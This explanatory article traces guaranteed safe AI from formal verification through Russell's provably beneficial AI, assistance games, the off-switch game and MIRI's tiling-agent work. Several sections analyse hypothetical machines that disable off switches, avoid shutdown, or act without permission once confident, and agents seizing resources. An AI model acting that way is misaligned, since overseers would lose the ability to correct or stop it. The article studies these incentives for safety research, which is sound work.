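# Origins of guaranteed safe AI: from provably beneficial AI to the 2024 position paper

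## What it means to guarantee that an AI system is safe

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee might be a mathematical proof that the system never breaks a stated rule, or a proved upper limit on the probability that it does. People other than the developer should be able to check the guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. Several of its seventeen authors had been working on separate versions of the idea for years. They took most of their techniques from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits.

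### Testing and proof

Developers mostly establish that a system works by trying it on some inputs and checking the outputs. Long before modern AI, Dijkstra (1970) explained the limits of such testing in *Notes on Structured Programming*, using the example of a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would only ever multiply a tiny fraction of those pairs, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so it had to be correct for all of them. Dijkstra concluded that tests can reveal errors but can never show that none remain. Testing a system as a black box only samples its behavior, so stronger assurance requires examining how the mechanism works inside.

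Tests can still provide an estimate of how often a system fails. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that a self-driving car which covers a million miles without help from its test driver probably fails less than once in a million miles. But the estimate only holds under the conditions of the test, and those can change. Human drivers might, for instance, get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. The problem is worse for chatbots, because some users deliberately look for failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

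*An introduction to model checking* (Merz, 2008) describes a small program that controls a lift, and two rules for it: the lift never goes above the top floor or below the bottom one, and it never passes a floor where someone has requested it. While the lift is moving, the controller takes it to the next floor in its current direction and stops it there if that floor has a request. While the lift is standing still, the controller looks for a request further on in the same direction, then in the opposite direction, and starts the lift only if it finds one. The only thing passengers can do in this model is request a floor where the lift isn't.

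A program called SPIN then does the checking. It starts from the initial state (where the lift is, whether it is moving, which requests are open) and works out every state that can follow, then every state that can follow those, until no new ones turn up. At each state it tests both rules. If one fails, SPIN can print the path that led there, a counterexample the programmer can replay. The check covers every sequence of requests that the model allows. With four floors, there are 6,151 states and the check takes 0.38 seconds; with six, there are 194,556 states and it takes just under ten seconds. Merz estimates that each extra floor increases the computation required about tenfold.

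Besides the controller, that result required a model of the surroundings (here the passengers and what they can do), a requirement precise enough for a computer to evaluate, and a method of checking that people trust, in this case SPIN. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) write the system as S, the environment as E and the required property as Φ. The verifier determines whether S satisfies Φ in E. If it does not, the verifier typically provides a counterexample; if it does, some tools provide a certificate of correctness. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the same scheme as E, M ⊨ P, where M is the system and P the property, and explains that including E makes the assumptions about the surroundings explicit. The 2024 position paper calls E the "world model" and Φ the "safety specification", and keeps the name "verifier" for the checking component.

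### Finding a proof and checking one

For the lift, there is a shorter proof than listing every state. It uses an inductive invariant, which Merz defines as a property that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. Such a property always holds. "The lift is on a floor that exists" is not an inductive invariant on its own, because a lift that is on the top floor and moving up satisfies it but violates it at the next step. The lift never enters that state, but the property alone does not rule it out.

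A stronger rule is that the lift is on a floor that exists and, whenever it is moving, there is an open request somewhere ahead of it. This holds at the start, when the lift stands still. Each pass through the controller's loop counts as one step. When the lift moves up one floor, the open request was on that floor or a higher one, so the floor exists, and either the lift stops there or the request is still ahead. A standing lift sets off only towards a request, and passengers can only add requests. Every step therefore preserves the rule, so the lift never leaves the building, however many floors it has.

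Finding the extra clause about open requests takes some insight, but checking the argument takes only a pass through each kind of step. The same is true for computer proofs. A program that searches for a proof has an enormous number of possible next moves at every point, while a program that checks a finished proof only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to the difference between finding a needle in a haystack and recognising a needle once it is in your hand. They add that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code.

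People can therefore use a proof from a source they don't trust. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied this idea in a system they called proof-carrying code. An operating system's core, the kernel, publishes a safety policy. Anyone who wants to run a program inside the kernel attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy, and the kernel validates the proof without relying on the author's reputation. This is much of the appeal for AI safety, because the untrusted author could be an AI system. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that however intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood.

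Checking a result can take much less computation than finding it, but proving that the checker is correct can take a lot of work. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) describes a checker that uses a 27-gigabyte log of about 70 million intermediate results from a long computer search. The checker treats the log as a set of untrusted hints, which lets it skip the search and run several orders of magnitude faster. *Keel* (2026), a proof checker for the Linux kernel, handles 98.6% of its certificates in about 12 to 13 microseconds each. But its developers also wanted a proof that the checker itself is correct, and one of the proofs linking its running code to its formal description is 52,398 lines long.

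A certificate also leaves people to judge whether the proven statement is the one they intended. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which a computer checks the proofs and no human reviews them, but the computer cannot make that judgment.

### The model and the building

Merz's model contains no cable, door or power cut, so SPIN's "yes" does not cover them. RWTH Aachen's *Quest for correctness*, a set of lecture slides on the same technique, warns that any such verification is "only as good as the model of the system". Merz adds that for large systems, engineers often have enough time and memory to check only an approximate model. A "yes" then no longer guarantees that the system is correct, and a reported error may come from the approximation. Even good approximations can take a long time to build. According to *Sciduction* (2012), engineers could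 need several months to model the timing and power use of a fairly simple microcontroller.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware they run on. They also offer a simple way to account for a faulty model. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the real system should meet the requirement with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a thousand steps, that is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and about 99.9% if ε is one in a million. Dijkstra used the same arithmetic in *Structured programming* in 1969 to show that if each of a program's N parts is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability p^N.

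The value of ε is a claim about the world, so no proof inside the model can establish it. Someone has to estimate it from observation, which means the guarantee still depends on testing.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that "provably safe" general AI is feasible and notes that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's theories are accurate within known domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay inside those domains. This reply seems good enough for physics, but the more serious danger for any such proof is that the modeller left out an ordinary fact, such as that a lift's cables can fray.

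### Why neural networks made this harder

In traditional verification, according to Seshia and colleagues, the system is precisely known, either as a program or as a circuit in a hardware description language. The lift controller fits this description, since a person wrote its rules and anyone can read them. A neural network is instead produced by training, which adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the outputs look right. No line in the result corresponds to "stop if this floor has a request". If training continues after deployment, the system that the proof describes also changes.

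The environment is also harder to model. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list all the variables that matter for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. Formal methods usually handle an uncertain environment by assuming it can do more than it really could, so that the proof errs on the side of safety. In traffic, this assumption produces so many false alarms that the verification becomes useless.

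The requirement itself can also be hard to specify. *VERIFAI* (2019) describes a formal specification as extremely difficult, "if not impossible", to write for a perception component such as one that tells humans from other objects in a camera image. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behavior of the whole car instead, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. This avoids having to define what a human looks like. Tegmark and Omohundro would rather avoid the difficulty by letting neural networks discover algorithms and write code, and then mostly deploying the code without the networks.

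Neither move helps when the requirement contains a word such as "harm". Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, report that no definition from the philosophical literature handles all the known examples, and that some authors would abandon the notion. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) quotes a description of harm as a "Frankensteinian jumble". According to *Counterfactual harm* (2022), the most widely accepted definition compares how a person fares with how they would have fared otherwise.

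Comparing an outcome with what would otherwise have happened can fail to identify harm. Suppose a lift door closes too early and breaks a passenger's arm, but a second fault would have broken the same arm a moment later. The passenger is no worse off than without the first fault, yet most people would say the door harmed them. *Counterfactual harm* keeps the comparison but handles such cases with a formal analysis of causes. Beckers and colleagues instead compare the outcome with a default level of welfare. Anyone writing a specification has to choose between these definitions, and a proof that a system causes no harm under one may not hold under the other.

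### Three questions about four words

Writers on this subject call systems "provably beneficial", "provably safe", "verified" or "guaranteed", and often use these terms interchangeably. To distinguish the claims, we can ask what the proof establishes, which object it is about, and what assumptions it depends on. For the lift, the proof establishes that two rules always hold for the controller program, assuming that passengers and machinery behave as modelled.

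Even in the lift example, a system can be safe without being beneficial, since a lift that never moves obeys both rules. In formal methods, both rules are safety properties, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Merz uses a different term, liveness, for the property that every request eventually brings the lift. For six floors, SPIN takes nearly eight times as long to check liveness as to check the two rules, and the check also assumes that no part of the system stays inactive forever. The 2024 paper uses "safety" more loosely, for whichever requirements matter most.

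| Term | What the proof would establish | About which object | Relative to which assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provably beneficial (Stuart Russell) | That a machine serves human preferences while uncertain what they are | The machine's behaviour towards people | How people's behaviour reflects their preferences |
| Provably safe (Tegmark and Omohundro) | That a system meets formal specifications set by humans | Software, hardware, a social system, or a mixture | That the specifications exclude the real dangers and the hardware behaves as described |
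| Verified (Seshia and colleagues) | That a system has a mathematically stated property | The whole AI-based system, learned parts included | The models of the environment and of the learned parts |
| Guaranteed safe (Dalrymple and colleagues) | That a system meets a safety specification, or a limit on how probable a violation is | The AI system with the hardware and software around it | The world model, including its stated uncertainty |

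An AI system could be called "verified" or "guaranteed safe" without anyone having proved that it will never do what it is forbidden to do. Seshia and colleagues ask for "strong, ideally provable" assurances, but they count as formal verification some simulation methods that only search for violations. Where no proof is available, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of the risk that converges on a true upper limit as computing time grows.

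### Main documents, 2014 to 2024

- 2014: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls in a comment for the website Edge for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values.
- 2016: Russell and colleagues publish *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which describes a game between a machine and a human whose goals the machine has to learn. In July, Seshia and colleagues release the first version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*.
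- 2019: Russell's book *Human Compatible* brings provably beneficial AI to a general readership.
- 2020: Christian Szegedy proposes training AI systems to translate mathematical texts into a language that computers can check.
- December 2022: David Dalrymple, who writes as "davidad", posts the Open Agency Architecture, a design that separates modelling the world, planning and acting.
- September 2023: Tegmark and Omohundro publish *Provably safe systems*.
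- Early 2024: Dalrymple sets out the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and in February the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio describes a "cautious scientist" AI.
- May 2024: Dalrymple and colleagues publish *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

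## Provably beneficial AI: Stuart Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, argued from 2014 on that the field had the wrong goal. AI researchers build machines that are good at achieving whatever objective people give them. Russell wanted machines that provably benefit people, even though nobody can write down exactly what people want.

### From "provably aligned" to "provably beneficial"

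The phrase "provably beneficial" began as "provably aligned with human values", which Russell used in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment published on Edge in November 2014. In a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford reprinted, he explained that he worried about machines that make very good decisions by a standard their designers got wrong, not about "spooky emergent consciousness".

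The earliest known use of "provably beneficial" came a few weeks later, though there may be earlier ones. In his slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell proposed "Provably* beneficial* AI" (the asterisks are his) and then asked "Yes, but how?" The slides are undated, but the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a talk by Russell with that title on 3 January 2015. The older wording, "provably aligned", was still in use that March, when an interviewer asked him what it meant in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

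The Puerto Rico slides also contain an idea much closer to guaranteed safe AI. Russell suggested that before deploying a superintelligent agent, people could ask a superintelligent verifier whether the agent's design was safe. He wondered whether checking such an agent would be any easier than making decisions as good as the agent's own. He went on to develop a different idea, that machines should learn what people value by observing them, alongside the broader agenda of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter from about 2017, Russell sounds doubtful about provably enforceable restrictions on an AI's behavior. He compares devising them to writing tax law without loopholes when the tax evaders are superintelligent. He nonetheless co-wrote the 2024 paper with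 sixteen others.

By 2017 Russell had settled on the term "provably beneficial". He used it in the titles of his talk at the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar conference that January, the project for which the Carnegie Corporation of New York made him a fellow in 2019, and chapter 8 of his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

### The case against fixed objectives

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, which Dalrymple and colleagues cite, calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model". People define an objective, and the machine works out which actions best achieve it. For a route planner, the objective might be a cost to minimise. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error, it is a reward function, which assigns a score to each step. Control theory, statistics and economics also take the objective as given. In an essay for Edge, Russell mocks the attitude this encourages,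 "The decisions are great, it's the utility function that's wrong", and points out that we would blame a person who behaved that way.

People often leave things out when they specify an objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Russell's textbook in which a robot vacuum cleaner earns a reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Russell had made the general point in Puerto Rico that if an objective omits something people care about, the best way to achieve it often pushes the omitted thing to an extreme.

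The machine may resist being switched off when people notice the mistake, because it can achieve more of almost any objective if it keeps running. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch the coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. The robot doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, only competence and an objective. Russell concludes that the standard model makes a loss of control "almost inevitable" once machines become capable enough.

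His alternative consists of three principles, which Russell (2017), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, the Asilomar talk, calls "three simple ideas":

1. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human values.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those values are.
3. Human behavior is the best source of information about them.

Russell explains that inverse reinforcement learning, the obvious way to apply these principles, is not quite enough. In this method, a machine observes someone's behavior and works out which reward function would explain it. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should learn to help the owner get coffee, not to get coffee for itself. It should also be able to ask questions, and the owner should be able to show it where the spare coffee is.

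Uncertainty about the objective changes a machine's behavior only if the machine can observe something that carries information about what people want, such as a person reaching for the off switch. Otherwise, the machine does best by maximizing the average of the possible objectives, which is just another fixed objective. Russell suggests that this may be why AI researchers had mostly ignored such uncertainty.

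An ordinary reinforcement learner could maximize its reward by seizing control of whatever supplies it. Under Russell's principles, a person who presses a reward button is giving evidence about their preferences, so a machine that took over the button would only lose information.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues turned these ideas into a game with two players, a human H and a robot R. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), though later papers usually call it an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) also credits a 2014 model by Fern and colleagues, in which an assistant infers a person's hidden goal. Because that model treated the person as part of the environment, it could not represent the person's incentive to teach.

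Formally, the game is a tuple M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states the world can be in, and A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and the machine.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) is the probability that the next state is s′, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible preferences. Each θ in Θ stands for one complete answer to the question of what the human wants.
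- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward both players receive. (This R is a function, not the robot.)
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability distribution from which the starting state and the human's preferences come.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count.

At the start, the human learns θ and the machine does not, though both know P₀. At each step, both see the current state, choose their actions and receive the same reward. Each then sees the other's action. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected sum of γ^t · R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ) over all steps t.

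Russell's assumption that the human "knows" θ means only that people act as if they knew it, even though they can't write down what they want. Similarly, people can hear the difference between "cat" and "cut" without being able to state the rule.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to illustrate the value of teaching. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that all values of θ are equally likely at first and that the true value is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a machine that sees two staples can infer only that θ is below one half. Its average estimate of θ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If the human instead makes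 one of each, worth 1, the machine can infer that the human has little preference between them. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gains 4.1 from the machine's choice after giving up 0.02 at the start.

Every such game has a best pair of strategies in which the machine needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ. This makes the best pair exponentially easier to compute than in cooperative games in general, though it can still be very hard. The best pair assumes that both players agreed on their strategies before the human learned θ. Real people and machines have made no such agreement, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that finding the best pair is not the same as solving the game in practice.

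### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same approach to a single decision. The machine is considering an action without knowing U, the action's value to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or press the off switch. Suppose the human always judges correctly, and the machine assigns probability 0.6 to U being +10 and 0.4 to U being −20.

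| Machine's choice | If U = +10 (probability 0.6) | If U = −20 (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is the machine's best choice because the human allows the action only when it is good. The machine and the human have the same payoff, so the machine has no reason to disable the switch.

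In general, E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0), where E means the expected value. The left side is the value of waiting for a human who allows the action exactly when U is positive. The right side is the value of the better of the other two choices. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be less than E[U] or 0. Waiting is strictly better if the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative.

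*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the setup by having "Nature" draw U at random before play begins, and the human can see the result but the machine cannot. If the switch were as likely to go off for good actions as for bad ones, say because lightning struck it, the machine would gain nothing by waiting. In the example, waiting would be worth −2 multiplied by the chance that the machine stayed on, so the machine would do at least as well by switching itself off.

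### When people make mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε. If the action is good, the human allows it with probability 1 − ε, which contributes 0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε). If it is bad, the human allows it by mistake with probability ε, which contributes 0.4 × (−20) × ε. Waiting is therefore worth 6 − 14ε. This is better for the machine than switching itself off as long as ε is below 3/7, or about 43%, so the human only has to be a little more reliable than a coin toss.

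Waiting for permission benefits a more confident machine only if the human errs much less often. If the probability that the action is good is 0.99 instead of 0.6, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε. The machine then does better by acting without permission if the human errs more than about 2% of the time.

Sometimes that is the right behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also derive a formula for the case where the machine's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

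Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises as U increases. C is the event that the human overrides the machine's best guess. The machine gains more by waiting when it is very uncertain and the human's decisions closely follow the action's real value, and less when its estimate is strongly positive or negative and the human often overrides it.

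Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. A machine that greatly overestimates its uncertainty will defer when it should act, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their model also makes the human's decision the only source of information about U. If there were another source, they note, the machine might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

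### How much "provably" covers

If the human never errs, waiting yields either 10 or 0, so the human is never worse off than without the machine, whatever they want. Russell makes a similar claim when he calls the robot "provably beneficial" in some cases, meaning that its availability raises the human's expected reward whatever their actual reward function is.

Russell claims this only for simple cases, and under assumptions that he calls "reasonable (if not strictly true)". At Asilomar in 2017, he described the plan as defining a formal problem and assuming that the robot solves it "arbitrarily well". The general result, that people are provably better off with the robot, was still a "desired theorem", and the framework would then move "gradually towards reality". In a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he still qualified the proof as holding "under certain assumptions".

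The assumptions about people look the weakest. Russell himself points out in his chapter that when two people play chess, one of them usually loses, but not on purpose. A machine that took every move as evidence of what the players wanted would conclude that the loser wanted to lose. Russell thinks machines will need much better models of human thinking before they can learn from irrational behavior. They will also have to weigh conflicting preferences and filter out those of evil people. He suggests that something like Kant's categorical imperative might help with the filtering, because nobody would get much reward if everyone valued other people's well-being at zero or less.

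A commenter in the LessWrong thread *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* went further and argued that no proof of alignment with human values can ever exist because "human being" has no mathematical definition. The off-switch proof avoids this problem because it assumes only a player whose decisions depend on U. But the objection has some force for a real machine, because its builder would have to specify whose behavior counts as evidence.

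### When the machine's model is wrong

These calculations all assume that the machine considers the right possibilities and gives them sensible probabilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer gets one sign wrong.

In Carey's game, the machine can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The unknown θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth 2 or −50. But in 10% of cases, the programmer has typed 2 + 52θ by mistake. The faulty machine then values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends and whatever it learns about θ. In the 5% of cases where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the human loses on average by playing.

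Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. The faulty machine treats an order to shut down only as evidence about θ, and under its formula, stopping isn't worthwhile for any value of θ.

Hard-wiring the switch works better. The human can recommend the safe action and press the switch if the machine does something else, which gives a value of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty machine will avoid the switch if it can find a way to. Carey considers giving the machine a large reward for shutting down, but then it shuts down even when it is working properly. Another option is to give it exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the machine's reward and fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward.

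This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the machine's beliefs about the human's preferences are correct. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports Carey's result as a condition on the theory, since the machine may still resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward function "is not appropriately specified". But an off switch is meant for when everything else has gone wrong, so the machine's incentive to obey it is a weak safeguard if it depends on the rest of the system working correctly.

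Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed faulty models as a topic for future work, and in 2017 Russell and three co-authors proposed a test for them. The machine would follow the human's recommendations for a while and check whether its model predicted them accurately. If it didn't, the machine would defer to the human permanently. Carey replied with the example of a machine that cannot tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. Its predictions look perfect because it records both as the same action, and when the trial period ends it chooses the bad one every time. CHAI (2022), the progress report of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, lists further extensions, including partial obedience, people who are unsure of their own preferences and the first studies with real people. Most of these relax the theory's assumptions about people, whereas Carey's objection concerns errors in the machine's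 model.

Carey ended by suggesting that the framework could accommodate a better design. A small, simple module would watch for shutdown commands and override the rest of the machine, and the machine would have no incentive to remove it. Programmers could rigorously verify the module even if they had made serious mistakes elsewhere. They would need a proof about one short piece of code, which is much more realistic than a correct model of everything people might want.

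### A machine with nothing left to learn

Even if the model is correct, the machine's incentive to defer may not last. The machine waits because the human might know better, which becomes less likely as the machine learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting shrinks to zero as the machine's uncertainty does. If the machine is certain that an action is worth 10, and the human would wrongly block it with probability ε, the machine gets 10 by acting and 10 × (1 − ε) by waiting, so any chance of human error is a reason not to wait.

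*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that an efficient solution to an assistance game might start with the human communicating the reward parameters to the machine, after which both run ordinary reinforcement learning. The machine would then be maximising a fixed objective, as in the standard model.

Russell's answer is that the machine "may never achieve complete certainty". This seems too weak, since a machine that is 99% sure already has reason to ignore a human who errs 3% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a better answer in a footnote. Even a machine that knew a person's preferences exactly might not know some fact that the person knows, and so choose an action the person can tell would be disastrous. U is the value of the action all things considered, so a machine that is unsure of the facts still has a reason to wait. But that reason weakens as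 machines come to know more than the people overseeing them, which is the situation that worried Russell.

A machine that knew everything relevant would not need an off switch. But a machine with a sign error can become just as confident as one that has learned the truth, and its own calculations would not reveal the difference. The objection from completed learning is therefore most serious when combined with Carey's.

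### Assistance games since 2025

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made larger ones solvable but described the field as "still far" from handling the real world. According to *AssistanceZero*, most earlier work used at most about ten possible reward parameters, in small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons. The *AssistanceZero* environment, modelled on the building game Minecraft, has about 10^400 possible goals.

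*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes, however, that even the improved planning methods are too slow to compute an assistant's strategy while the assistant is running. The paper instead gives exact solutions for a restricted class of games in which a single step can resolve the assistant's uncertainty.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also co-wrote, goes some way towards replacing the assumption that the machine plays perfectly. It analyses a game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the human has a preference that the assistant can't see. The human acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. With only ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10^20 pairs of strategies, far too many to try one by one.

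The paper describes efficient algorithms with a proved bound on how far their total reward can fall below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight. Over T rounds, any shortfall grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, making the bound on this average ten times smaller takes ten thousand times as many rounds, or a hundred times as many if the two players start with a shared code that links the human's actions to the assistant's strategies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage on these terms, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

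This is progress, because the result covers algorithms that a computer can run. It also allows preferences to change from round to round, so the assistant always has more to learn. But the result requires that preferences not change in response to what the assistant does, and people's preferences often do. The human must also follow an algorithm that works out, in each round, what a central planner would have both players do given all the preferences so far, and few people would use an assistant that way.

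To apply any of these results to a real system, someone would have to show that the system is the kind of player the theorem describes. In the lift example, SPIN checked the controller's own rules. The off-switch theorem, by contrast, assumes a machine that already maximises the human's payoff and has the right beliefs, and describes that machine's incentives. A developer with a trained neural network would still have to prove that training had produced such a machine, or prove something directly about what the network does in a model of the world.

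## Proofs of safety before 2022: self-improving machines and verified AI

Long before the term "guaranteed safe AI" was in use, two groups of researchers tried to prove properties of AI systems. One group worried about machines that rewrite their own code, because a proof about the original program may not apply to the rewritten one. The other, from formal methods, wanted to extend the checks that engineers run on circuits and software to self-driving cars and other systems with learned parts. People from both groups later coauthored the 2024 position paper, among them Steve Omohundro, who wrote about self-improving machines, and Sanjit Seshia, Jeannette Wing and Christian Szegedy, who worked on verification and machine-checked proof.

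### A machine that proves its own improvements

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself.

The program starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world, and an ordinary reinforcement learner will do for this. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, the rewards and costs, and whatever the designers know about the environment. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms is that total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads "11". The program's goal is to maximise a utility function, typically

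u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at step t, and T is the machine's last step. E_μ is the expected value under a probability distribution μ. This distribution may be unknown to the machine, but the axioms specify a set M of distributions that contains it.

The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove a "target theorem" about each, namely that switching to the candidate now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When the searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the candidate, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

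Schmidhuber proves that such a machine will not take a small improvement that would make it miss a larger one, provided that its axioms are consistent (no contradiction follows from them). Suppose a rewrite available now would add 10 to the total reward, while waiting a week would lead to one that adds 50, and taking the first rules out the second. Leaving the code as it is includes continuing the search, so the utility of doing so already counts the later rewrite. The target theorem for the first rewrite is therefore false, and the machine keeps searching.

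The machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, either because no proof exists or because it doesn't have time to find one. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, since he thinks humans couldn't do much in such cases either.

However, the proofs concern usefulness, which is defined by the reward axioms. A Gödel machine rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up could prove that it should rewrite itself to dump and collect the same dirt faster. The design therefore follows Russell's "standard model" but adds a proof. Like guaranteed safe AI, it requires a proof about a change's consequences, based on an explicit description of the world, before the change takes effect. Schmidhuber also notes that the utility function could favor the worst case over the average. Later safety proposals similarly call for guarantees that hold for the worst distribution in a set.

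### Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted proofs about an AI's goal. In the early 2000s he began using the term "Friendly AI" for an AI that benefits people and keeps doing so however often it rewrites itself.

*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) explains why MIRI did not expect this to happen by default. An artificial agent has no particular reason to share human motives, whether a lust for power or a sense of fairness. And since more resources help with nearly any goal, a superintelligent agent would have an incentive to take the ones people are using.

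Small risks add up when a machine repeatedly rewrites itself, because its goal has to stay the same through every rewrite. Testing can't easily show that the risk per rewrite is low enough, so it was natural to look for proofs.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), which came out of two MIRI workshops, studies agents that approve the construction of successors very similar to themselves, with similar goals. Each successor can then do the same, so the agents repeat like tiles. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the obvious design, an agent that acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe, cannot in general approve a successor that follows the same rule. They called this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

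### Why a system cannot vouch for its equal

Let T be the formal theory in which the agent writes its proofs. T must include basic arithmetic, which can express statements about proofs because proofs are strings of symbols, and strings can be encoded as numbers. □φ means "T proves φ". The question is whether the parent agent may build a successor that also acts only on proofs in T.

1. The parent has to prove that every action the successor takes will be safe.
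2. It knows the successor's rule, so it can prove that if the successor takes an action b, then □Safe(b), meaning that T proves b is safe.
3. To conclude that b really is safe, the parent needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b). It needs this for every action the successor might take, because it can't foresee which proofs the successor will find.
4. Löb's theorem is that whenever T proves □φ → φ, T also proves φ. So if the parent could prove step 3 for every action, T would prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.
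5. If T is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, it doesn't prove that disastrous actions are safe. The parent is therefore stuck at step 3.

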